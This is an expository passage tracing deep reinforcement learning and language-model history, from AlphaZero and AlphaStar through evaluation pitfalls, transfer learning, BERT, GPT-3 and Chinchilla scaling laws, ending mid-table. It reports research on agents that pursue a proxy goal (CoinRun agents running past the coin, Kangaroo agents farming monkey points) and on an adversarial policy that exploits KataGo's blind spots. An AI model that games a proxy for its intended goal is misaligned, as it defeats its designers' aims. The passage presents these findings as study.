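AlphaGo Zero still assumed that a position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected, and that every game ends in a win or a loss. Both assumptions suit Go but not chess, where pawns move in only one direction and games can end in a draw. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped them in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, used nearly the same settings for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players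 can return captured pieces to the board as their own.

In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, two draws and eight losses. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, 60–40. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search towards the few most promising moves.

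Chess experts objected that a fixed minute per move and a small memory had handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind answered in 2018 with a 1,000-game match under normal tournament timing, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish after only four hours of training, but that training used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate games.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong. DeepMind used the same method for every game but trained a separate network for each, and what the chess network learned did not help the shogi network.

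### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

In board games, both players see the whole board and make a small number of moves, whereas Dota 2 and StarCraft II hide most of the opponent's actions and run in real time, with thousands of decisions per game. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base over about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how OpenAI built a system for one-on-one games and later extended it to full teams.

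The resulting program, OpenAI Five, learned by self-play without human games or tree search. It played about 80% of its games against its current version and the rest against older ones, so that it could still beat earlier strategies. Because a win is a rare signal, the designers also rewarded it for intermediate gains such as gold and kills. OpenAI estimated that it played the equivalent of 45,000 years of games in ten months.

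In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost two matches of Dota 2 against professional teams. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Both teams had to choose from 17 of the more than 100 heroes in the game, and the rules excluded some items. The program received the positions and health of units as numbers, so it didn't have to read the screen. OpenAI then let the public play against the program online, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games.

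DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating human games of StarCraft II, in which each player builds an economy and an army. It then trained by RL in a league of many agents. In ordinary self-play, each new strategy can beat the last but lose to an older one, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some agents in the league therefore trained only to exploit weaknesses in the others.

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by 5–0 each. Each of its agents had trained on up to 200 years of play. The matches used one map and one of the game's three races, which was not TLO's usual one. AlphaStar could view all the visible parts of the map at once, while its opponents had to move a camera. A version that also had to move a camera lost to MaNa the following month.

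A later version, described in *Nature* in October 2019, used a camera view, had a limit on how fast it could act, and played all three races. Playing anonymously online, it ranked above 99.8% of active players. The online games were a fairer test of general strength than the December matches, though they were not a victory over the world's best player.

### What made games tractable, and why robots were harder

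All these programs could practise the real task in a fast simulator. A few lines of code reproduce the rules of chess exactly, so a move that works in AlphaZero's training works the same way in a match. Tree search depends even more on having the exact rules, because it must compute the position that would follow from a move nobody has played. Silver and colleagues listed perfect knowledge of the rules first among the human contributions that remained in AlphaGo Zero.

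A program can also check who won a game without asking a person, and Atari games award points along the way. Losing does no harm, so a program can lose millions of games as it learns, and developers can run thousands of games at once by adding machines. In two-player games, self-play provides an opponent of suitable strength. A beginner that always faced a champion would lose every game and learn little about which moves were better. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half the time, and the copy improves as it does. Programs learned to play many Atari games without self-play, but they struggled with Montezuma's Revenge, where neither an opponent nor the score guides early learning.

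Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that learning without human data would help where expert knowledge is expensive, unreliable or unavailable. But many such problems also lack an exact simulator, and practicing in the physical world is slow. A robot arm that tried to pick up an object every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 19 months to make 4.9 million attempts, the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. The arm also wears out, somebody has to put the objects back, and a camera or other sensor has to detect whether each attempt succeeded.

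Robots could learn by RL when engineers supplied some of the missing conditions. In 2018 Google researchers used a form of Q-learning to train seven robot arms to pick objects out of bins. The arms could check whether each grasp had worked, then drop the object back in the bin for the next attempt. After about 580,000 attempts over four months, they picked up unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. Few household or factory tasks are as easy to check and repeat.

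Simulation can supply more trials, but a simulator only approximates friction, flexible materials and the delay in a motor, and a policy may learn behavior that works only because of the simulator's errors. To try to prevent this when it trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube in 2019, OpenAI varied the simulated cube's size, friction and many other properties, so that the real cube would look like one more variation. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the real hand completed the hardest scrambles 20% of the time. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and the RL policy only had to turn them without dropping the cube.

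## From 2017: how deep reinforcement learning fails when the test changes

In most of the victories in games, an agent practised one game for as long as its developers' resources allowed, and the developers then scored it on that same game. From 2017 researchers began to change these conditions by limiting the practice, repeating the training with different random numbers, or altering the game. Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who worked on the methods. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) wrote that when people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and that he thought he was right at least 70% of the time.

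### The cost of practice

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six improvements to DQN in one program. As Irpan noted, Rainbow needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, before its median score over 57 Atari games matched human performance. Most people pick up these games within minutes. The previous record for matching human performance was 70 million frames, and the 2015 DQN did not match it even after 200 million.

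To compare scores across games, researchers use the scale from DeepMind's tests of DQN:

normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

The human player had practised for about two hours. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference scores of 0.1 for random play and 12.1 for the human in Boxing, and 227.8 and 7,127.7 in Alien. DreamerV3, a program described below, scored 82 in Boxing and 1,118 in Alien after two hours of play, which rescale to 683% and 13%. A few games like Boxing can lift the mean far above 100% even when the agent is worse than a person at most games, so the median is usually more informative.

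The human baseline is also modest. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that one of the strongest agents has a mean score of over 11,000% relative to this baseline, while human world records average 123,000%.

The usual test of sample efficiency is Atari 100k, which allows an agent 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues published in 2021, was the first program to pass the human level on this test in both mean and median score. Unlike AlphaZero, it doesn't need the exact rules of the game, because it learns a model that predicts the result of each action and uses that model to search.

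BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), from 2023, reached about human level without search. It uses a much larger network than DQN and learns more from each step. At its best setting, it makes eight updates per step, 32 times as many as DQN, which makes one every four steps. BBF resets part of its network at intervals because networks trained this intensively gradually lose their ability to learn.

Enlarging the network further doesn't always help. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, ran BBF with two updates per step to save computation, and it reached 84% of the human level. When they made the network about five times larger, the score fell to 72%. Five networks of the original size, trained largely separately and with their value estimates averaged, reached 96% but took eight times as much computation as one.

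DreamerV3 also learns a world model, which is a model of the game, and trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. On Atari 100k its mean is 125% and its median 49%, according to *DyMoDreamer* (2025), which reports 157% and 71% for a modified version. The best published results belong to programs that also search. In 2025 *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* called EfficientZero V2 the state of the art. Its designers had reported a mean of about 243% and a median of about 129%.

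The fall from 83 hours to two reflects real progress but overstates it somewhat. Atari 100k leaves out games that need advanced exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge, so the two figures cover different sets of games. Better tuning of old methods also contributed. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) came close to Rainbow's original median score with a twentieth of the data. Researchers have also developed these methods on the same few dozen games for years, so the two hours don't include all the practice that went into choosing the settings.

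The remaining games are still hard partly because of exploration. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road full of traffic, and an agent that moves at random will almost never get across within the allowed time. DreamerV3 scored 0, compared with about 30 for the human player.

### Ten runs that looked like two algorithms

A number called the seed determines the network's starting parameters and the agent's random exploration, so changing only the seed gives a new run of the same experiment.

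In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues used one algorithm, TRPO, to train a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard statistical test showed that chance alone would produce a difference that large with a probability of 0.0016. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had already reported the same effect with TRPO and a second algorithm.

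Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the experiment shows that a misleading split can occur but not how often. A simpler case gives a rough idea. Irpan trained an agent ten times to balance a pendulum, one of the easiest tasks in the field, and three of the runs failed. If every run has a 30% chance of failing, a team that does five runs has a 17% chance of seeing no failures and a 16% chance of seeing three or more. If a successful run scores 100 and a failed one 0, about one team in six would report an average of 100 and another one in six would report 40 or less, for the same algorithm.

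Deep RL papers normally used five runs or fewer. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that this was true of every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, and of their own. Some papers averaged only the best runs, which would have completely hidden the pendulum failures.

Results also varied with the implementation and the network size, not just the seed. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with networks of the same size, and the average rewards were 1,939, 834 and 205. For another algorithm, PPO, a larger policy network lowered the average from 2,201 to −1,180. A researcher who compares a carefully tuned new method with somebody else's untuned version of an old one can therefore find a large improvement that has little to do with the new idea.

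Irpan theorizes that RL is so much less stable than supervised learning because the agent depends on its own data, which magnifies early luck. An agent that happens to find reward early gets good examples to learn from and improves quickly, but one that doesn't may predict with increasing confidence that nothing it tries will work.

### Repairing the statistics

More runs would fix the problem, but they take a lot of computing time. Google Research's *Reducing the Computational Cost of Deep Reinforcement Learning Research* estimates that five runs of Rainbow on 57 games took 34,200 GPU hours, or almost four years on a single GPU.

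Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained each of five algorithms 100 times on every game in Atari 100k. They then repeatedly drew small groups of runs from the 100, treating each group as a published experiment, to measure how much the median scores varied. Comparing medians required closer to 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly assumed were enough. One algorithm that had looked worse than another in the published results may have been better.

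Some reported gains came from a change in scoring. The paper that introduced the algorithm CURL reported its highest score during training, while others reported the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older algorithm, DER, the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL.

They proposed several tools that work with only a few runs. One replaces the mean and the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For example, the eight scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1.4, 2.5 and 11, given as multiples of the human level, have a mean of 2.0, mostly because of the 11. Their median is 0.4, and it would stay at 0.4 if the 1.4 became 2.4. The interquartile mean is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 1.4) / 4 = 0.6, which ignores the extreme score but still uses half of the data. The results quoted above from Feigenbaum and colleagues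 are interquartile means.

Another tool estimates the uncertainty by resampling. A program randomly draws as many runs for each game as there were originally, with repeats allowed, and then computes the interquartile mean over all games. It does this thousands of times, and the range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. This works well with ten runs per game, but with three the interval is too narrow.

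Agarwal and colleagues also computed how likely a new method is to beat an old one on a randomly chosen task. On Procgen, a set of games described below, several new methods had only a 50–70% chance of beating the methods their designers claimed to have improved on. In one case the chance was 40–50%.

Their tools have spread, but few researchers do many more runs than before. In the Atari results of *NASDAQ* (2026), each figure still comes from five seeds. One algorithm's average score in Bank Heist is 180, with a confidence interval from 34 to 432. Many of the small improvements published in RL are therefore uncertain. The large ones are more certain, because lucky seeds can't explain how the practice needed for human-level scores fell from 83 hours to two.

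### Random search on the standard robots

Even a reliable score can mislead if the task is too easy. After Atari, the most popular tests in deep RL involved simulated robots learning to walk or run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) looked for the simplest method that could pass these tests.

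They used no neural network. Each motor command was a weighted sum of the robot's joint positions, speeds and similar measurements. To improve the weights θ, their program picks N random directions δ₁ to δ_N. For each direction it tries the robot twice, once with the weights moved slightly in that direction and once with them moved equally far the opposite way. The basic update is

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σₖ [ r(θ + νδₖ) − r(θ − νδₖ) ] δₖ

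Here r is the total reward of a trial, ν is the size of the change, and α sets the step size. If moving in one direction gives a reward of 1,200 and moving the opposite way gives 1,000, the weights shift in the first direction, in proportion to the difference of 200. The method is at least 50 years old. Mania and colleagues refined it by adjusting the step for how much the rewards varied, putting all the measurements on a common scale, and ignoring the least promising directions.

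This was enough to match or beat the sample efficiency of the best deep RL methods on these robots. On Humanoid, supposedly the hardest of them, it found weights with an average reward of over 11,500, the highest anyone had reported. It also used at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competing method.

The result resembles Pollack and Blair's backgammon experiment, where randomly altering a network's weights also worked better than expected. In both cases the success of a crude method is evidence that the task was easier than people had thought. Recht went further in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), arguing that these tests rewarded exploiting approximations in the physics simulator more than learning a sensible way to walk.

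Random search was not a general replacement for deep RL. The simulated robots supply exact joint positions, so a weighted sum is enough to control them, whereas an Atari agent first has to find objects such as the ball in an image. Results also still depended on the random seed. In 100 runs on Humanoid with different seeds, a quarter reached a good score within 13 minutes, and half took more than 21 minutes or never reached it.

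### Learning the levels by heart

An Atari game starts in nearly the same way every time, so an agent can do well by memorising what to do at each point. Testing it on the same game can't reveal this, just as testing an image classifier on its training pictures can't reveal that it has memorised them.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI built a game called CoinRun for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, and a program can generate an unlimited number of levels. The team trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on few levels solved nearly all of those levels but failed many of the new ones. This gap was substantial below about 4,000 training levels and had not entirely closed at 16,000. Agents did best on new levels when every level they met in training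 was also new.

A deeper network narrowed the gap between training and test levels, and so did methods from image recognition, such as dropout and random changes to the image. This is evidence that the agents were overfitting in the ordinary sense, and that people had missed it because they didn't use separate test levels.

In 2020 the OpenAI group extended the idea to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Agents usually needed 500 to 1,000 training levels before they could handle new ones at all, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 to do as well on new levels as on the training levels. In another experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order, much as people do in many video games. They got steadily better at the first few levels, which looked like ordinary learning, but they learned almost nothing that helped them on new levels.

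Training on varied levels only helps an agent cope with changes in the features that varied. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on many such levels for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), then moved the coin. The agents still ran and jumped skilfully, but they often went past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so this was the same problem as in the example of the cows on grass. Placing the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels reduced the problem.

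### Easier games, lower scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents mostly on easier versions of their games, because failure on a harder version may only reflect the added difficulty. They changed values in the console's memory while the game was running, for example to remove enemies or recolour objects. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames each.

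| Change to the game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

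Pong is the clearest case. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good clue to the ball's height. Most of the agents had learned to rely on this clue. When the opponent stood still, they missed balls that were in plain view and lost heavily. Earlier researchers had inspected which parts of the screen influenced such agents and found the ball and both paddles. This looked like sensible play, and the shortcut became apparent only when the game was changed.

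About 130 people also played 15 of the games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played the changed version for 15 minutes. People scored higher on the changed version in 13 games, mostly by a lot. They scored slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was new. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

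The comparison with people is not quite fair. People always played the changed version last, after more practice, and they could keep learning during the test while the agents could not. Some of the changes also removed a source of points. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to rescue her child but also scores by punching monkeys. The agents had learned to collect points from the monkeys, so they scored almost nothing when the monkeys were removed. They failed to pursue the designers' goal, but they had followed the reward they were given. Neither objection explains the results in Pong and Breakout, where the task and the points stayed the same.

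Agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels coped well with new colours, as expected. Most still did badly when the game's behaviour changed. One kind, which chose its actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of its score in 9 of the 15 games.

### World models and learned rules

The methods that need less practice might also generalise better. A world model stores how the game works separately from what to do in it, so some of that knowledge could remain useful when the task changes. DreamerV3 offers indirect support. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and it was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes a long series of steps, without human examples. But it trained separately on each task, and Blüml and colleagues did not test an agent with a world model. A model trained only on moving opponents may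 also make bad predictions about one that stands still.

People designed the update rules of DQN, PPO and the other algorithms by hand, but a newer approach is to learn the rule. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the hand-designed rule with a second network. This network receives an agent's outputs and rewards over time and produces targets for the agent's own network to move towards. The researchers trained many agents with the learned rule and repeatedly adjusted it to increase the agents' reward.

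The resulting method, DiscoRL, beat existing ones on the 57 Atari games used to develop it. It also beat the published results on Procgen, whose games were not used in its development. This is good evidence that a learning rule can carry over to unfamiliar games. But only the learning rule carried over, and agents still had to practise each new game to become skilled at it. An agent trained by DiscoRL on ordinary Pong could still learn to watch the opponent's paddle, because the rewards would not discourage it.

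### Defeating a superhuman Go program

Self-play may not prevent such shortcuts, even though the opponent keeps improving and could exploit any weakness. It can leave a program with a narrow range of experience, as Tesauro had suggested when he explained TD-Gammon's success. Irpan described an experiment in which pairs of agents learned laser tag by playing each other. The agents played well against their training partners but badly against agents from another run that differed only in its random seed.

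Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether this weakness remains at the highest level of skill in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo is a free program that learned Go by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and is stronger than any human player. The researchers kept its parameters fixed and used RL to train an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength.

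The opponent was not good at Go, but it won by steering the game into positions where KataGo made serious blunders, most often by misjudging whether a large ring of its own stones was safe from capture. The same strategy also beat other superhuman Go programs that the opponent had never practised against. Human experts could learn it too. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, had won 14 of 15 games with it without help from a computer during play.

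Unlike an adversarial image, which alters pixels, this attack uses only legal moves, so every position could occur in an ordinary game. KataGo was strong on average, but that strength came from positions that strong players tend to reach and didn't guarantee good play in others. People blunder too, but a person who lost to the same trick ten times would start to look out for it, while KataGo would not, because its parameters don't change between games.

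Wang and colleagues found that training the program on the games it lost did not remove its central weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). The first was a version of KataGo whose developers had added positions from such attacks to its training. For the second, the researchers alternated between training a new attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with another kind, a transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness.

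Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood an attacker trained specifically against the defended program. The new attackers won 91% of their games against the first defence, 81% against the second and 78% against the third, again by causing blunders a human player would not make. The third result suggests that the weakness doesn't come from one type of network. The first two defences failed much as those for image classifiers had. Go may even be easier to defend than most cases, because a program can generate its own practice games.

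## 2014 to 2023: transfer learning, then scale

DQN and AlphaZero had to learn every new game from scratch. By 2014, image recognition developers were avoiding this by fine-tuning networks already trained on ImageNet. Language researchers made the same approach work for text in 2018, and from 2020 they found that a large enough model could often do a new task with no further training.

### Which layers of a network transfer

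Networks trained on photographs almost always learn a first layer whose units respond to edges at various angles or to blobs of colour. The last layer has to be specific to its task, because each of its units stands for one category. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured where in the network features change from general to specific.

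In 2014, Jason Yosinski and colleagues randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 pictures each, and trained an eight-layer network much like AlexNet on each half. Then they copied the first few layers of the network trained on A into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B, starting from random parameters. If the new network did as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers were general enough to serve both tasks.

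The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Copying three layers reduced accuracy slightly, and copying four to seven reduced it more. The features' specialisation to their original task explained only part of this loss. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied the lower layers of network B, froze them, and retrained the upper layers on the same task. Accuracy still fell when they split the network in the middle, most of all after the fourth or fifth layer. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and the new upper layers could not relearn this fit while the lower ones stayed frozen. Specialisation was the main cause of the loss only at layers six and seven.

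Transfer also depended on how similar the tasks were. When A and B were random halves, both contained some cats and some vehicles, and copying seven layers lowered accuracy by only 8%. When A held man-made objects and B natural ones, the drop was 25%. Features copied between these dissimilar tasks were still far better than random ones, which left the network close to guessing when used in three or more layers.

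When the copied layers could keep learning, transfer improved performance instead of reducing it. Networks that started with layers from A did about 1.6% better on B than networks trained only on B, and 2.1% better if at least five layers were copied. The extra training time doesn't explain this, because the control networks trained for just as long and hardly improved. The gain is notable because B was already a large dataset, and most people had thought of transfer as a way to make up for having little data.

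The help mattered more for small datasets. With shorter training, the same design reached 55% accuracy with up to 1,300 pictures per category and 38% with 250. With 100 it did no better than chance, perhaps partly because the settings did not suit so little data.

### Language models that could be fine-tuned

Before 2018, most language systems transferred only their first layer, a table that turns each word into a list of numbers. The layers above it started from random parameters for every task. Earlier attempts to fine-tune a whole language model had needed millions of documents from the target domain. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) argued that fine-tuning the whole model was a sound idea, and that researchers had lacked a way to do it without making the model forget what it had already learned.

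Howard and Ruder's method, ULMFiT, used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. They first trained the network to predict the next word in 103 million words of Wikipedia, then in text from the target task, such as film reviews, ignoring the labels. Finally, they added two small layers and trained the network to predict the labels.

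They took several precautions to keep the network from forgetting. They changed the lower layers, which hold the most general knowledge, in smaller steps than the upper ones, and in the last stage they added layers to the training one at a time, starting from the top. Without these precautions, the error on film reviews was lowest after about one pass through the data, then rose as the network overfitted and forgot what it had learned earlier. McCloskey and Cohen had seen the same kind of forgetting in 1989 in networks trained on single-digit sums.

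With 100 labelled film reviews, ULMFiT did as well as a network trained from scratch on 1,000. Given 50,000 unlabelled reviews as well, it matched a network trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled ones. Pretraining helped less when there were more labels. It cut the error from 10.7% to 5.7% on a set of 5,500 questions, but only from 5.5% to 5.4% on 120,000 news articles.

### The Transformer

An LSTM has to process each text in order, because its summary after the hundredth word depends on its summary after the ninety-ninth. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that backpropagation also has to go one word at a time, from last to first, so the training time grows with the length of the text no matter how many processors are available.

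Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the running summary. Their network, the Transformer, lets every token draw directly on every other token, through an operation called attention. Each token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies a token's query with the key of each token in the text to get a score for how relevant that token is, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

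attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of a query, and softmax turns scores into weights. In "The soup was cold so Ana heated it", suppose the query for "it" scores 3 against "soup" and 0 against the other seven words. The weight for "soup" is then e³ / (e³ + 7), or 74%, so the new representation of "it" comes mostly from "soup". No token's result depends on another token's result in the same layer, so a graphics processor can process the whole text at once. Attention alone ignores word order, so the network also receives a separate signal for each token's position.

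In training, the full text is already known, so a Transformer can learn to predict every next token simultaneously, provided that each prediction uses only earlier tokens. The trained model still has to write new text one token at a time. The number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs four times as many.

On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the large Transformer scored 28.4 for overlap with human translations. Google's earlier recurrent system had scored 24.6 with about the same training compute, and the best previous combination of several networks had scored 26.4 with over three times as much. These systems differed in many details, so the comparison shows only roughly how much the design itself contributed, which researchers later measured more directly. The Transformer also fits Hooker's account of the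 hardware lottery. Vaswani and colleagues chose their form of attention over a rival partly because existing software could do the calculations it required, multiplying tables of numbers, very fast.

### GPT and BERT

In 2018 OpenAI combined the Transformer with pretraining. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer model called GPT to predict the next token in over 7,000 unpublished books, as described in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. To fine-tune it, they rewrote each task as a single stretch of text. For natural language inference, for example, they joined the two sentences with a marker. Only a small output layer and a few marker symbols started from random parameters.

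Unlabelled text was valuable because labels were scarce. The largest labelled dataset in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, had 392,000 examples, and the smallest that researchers usually reported results on had about 2,500. Next-token prediction needs no labels, and doing it well takes varied knowledge. In "She put the milk back in the ...", grammar narrows down the next word, but predicting "fridge" also requires knowing where people keep milk. Fine-tuning still needed labels, but far fewer, because the model no longer had to learn English from them.

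GPT raised the best score on GLUE from 68.9 to 72.8. In language too, transferring the higher layers helped. When Radford and colleagues transferred only some of GPT's layers, each additional layer improved the results, by up to 9% in total on the inference dataset MNLI.

GPT was trained to predict the next word, so it could use only the words to the left of each position. This is a handicap when the task is to understand a complete sentence. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), from Google, solved the problem by hiding words instead. The training program picks 15% of the tokens in a passage at random, and the model has to recover them from the words on both sides.

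In a passage of 500 tokens, that means 75 tokens to recover. About 60 become a special mask symbol, seven or eight become a random word, and seven or eight stay the same. The mask symbol never appears in fine-tuning, so masking all 75 would make pretraining less like fine-tuning. With this mixture, any ordinary-looking word could be wrong, so the model has to form a useful representation of every one. BERT also learned to predict whether the second of two sentences followed the first in the original text or came from elsewhere. Its pretraining text was about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia.

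Fine-tuning then adds one output layer and adjusts all the parameters on a labelled dataset. This took at most an hour on a single Google processor for each task Devlin and colleagues tried. BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE's public ranking, 7.7 points more than GPT. The table shows some of the tasks. The smaller BERT has about 110 million parameters, as many as GPT, and the larger one has 340 million.

| Task (labelled examples) | Best before GPT | GPT | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
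|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, MNLI (392,000) | 80.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (67,000) | 93.2 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (8,500) | 35.0 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| Inference, RTE (2,500) | 61.7 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Average of eight tasks | 74.0 | 75.1 | 79.6 | 82.1 |

The smaller BERT scored 4.5 points higher than GPT without being larger. Most of that gain probably came from using the context on both sides of a word, but BERT was also trained on Wikipedia and GPT was not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Tripling the number of parameters added another 2.5 points. The gain was large even on RTE, which has so few training examples (2,500) that a bigger network might have been expected to memorise them and do worse on new ones.

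Progress came in a burst, with GLUE scores rising by more than 11 points within a year. But BERT's failures on the word-overlap test HANS showed that the models understood less than their scores suggested.

### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

BERT still needed a labelled dataset and a separate copy of the model for each task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI removed both requirements with GPT-3. Like GPT, it was a Transformer trained to predict the next token, but it had 175 billion parameters, about 1,600 times as many. It trained on 300 billion tokens.

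To give GPT-3 a task, a user writes a few solved examples into the prompt, the text the model continues. After "dog: chien, house: maison, bread:", the most probable continuation is "pain", because a text that starts this way is almost certainly a list of French translations. The examples don't change the model's parameters, so it retains nothing from them after that prompt.

With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. A fine-tuned BERT scored 69.0 and the best fine-tuned model 89.0. On one task, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing. It could also add three-digit numbers with 80% accuracy, although nobody had trained it specifically on arithmetic. When Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of their addition problems, they found only 17. The model's errors often came from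 failing to carry a 1, which also suggests that it was computing the answers rather than recalling them.

GPT-3 handled new tasks without further training, which addresses the complaint that deep learning is shallow more directly than fine-tuning does. This doesn't settle the matter, because the training data contained a large part of the public internet, including translated word lists and school arithmetic. A task that was new to the developers may already have appeared in that data.

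### Scaling laws

OpenAI had reason to expect that a model as large as GPT-3 would be better than smaller ones. Earlier in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had trained Transformers of different sizes and found that, when data were plentiful, the pretraining loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model therefore lowered its loss by about 5%, and this held over several orders of magnitude in model size.

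They also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. According to their fit, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model more than five times larger but train it on less than twice as much text. Developers followed this advice and built very large models trained on comparatively little text. GPT-3, for example, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

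Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models. They fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because the next word is not always predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The researchers chose the constants A, B, a and b to fit their results. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

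Since a and b are similar, the two terms are about equally hard to reduce, and it is best to increase model size and the amount of data together. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* recommends doubling the number of tokens whenever the number of parameters doubles. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

DeepMind tested the prediction by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same training budget as DeepMind's existing model Gopher but a quarter of the parameters. The formula gives the following losses.

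| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from finite size, A/N^a | 0.05 | 0.08 |
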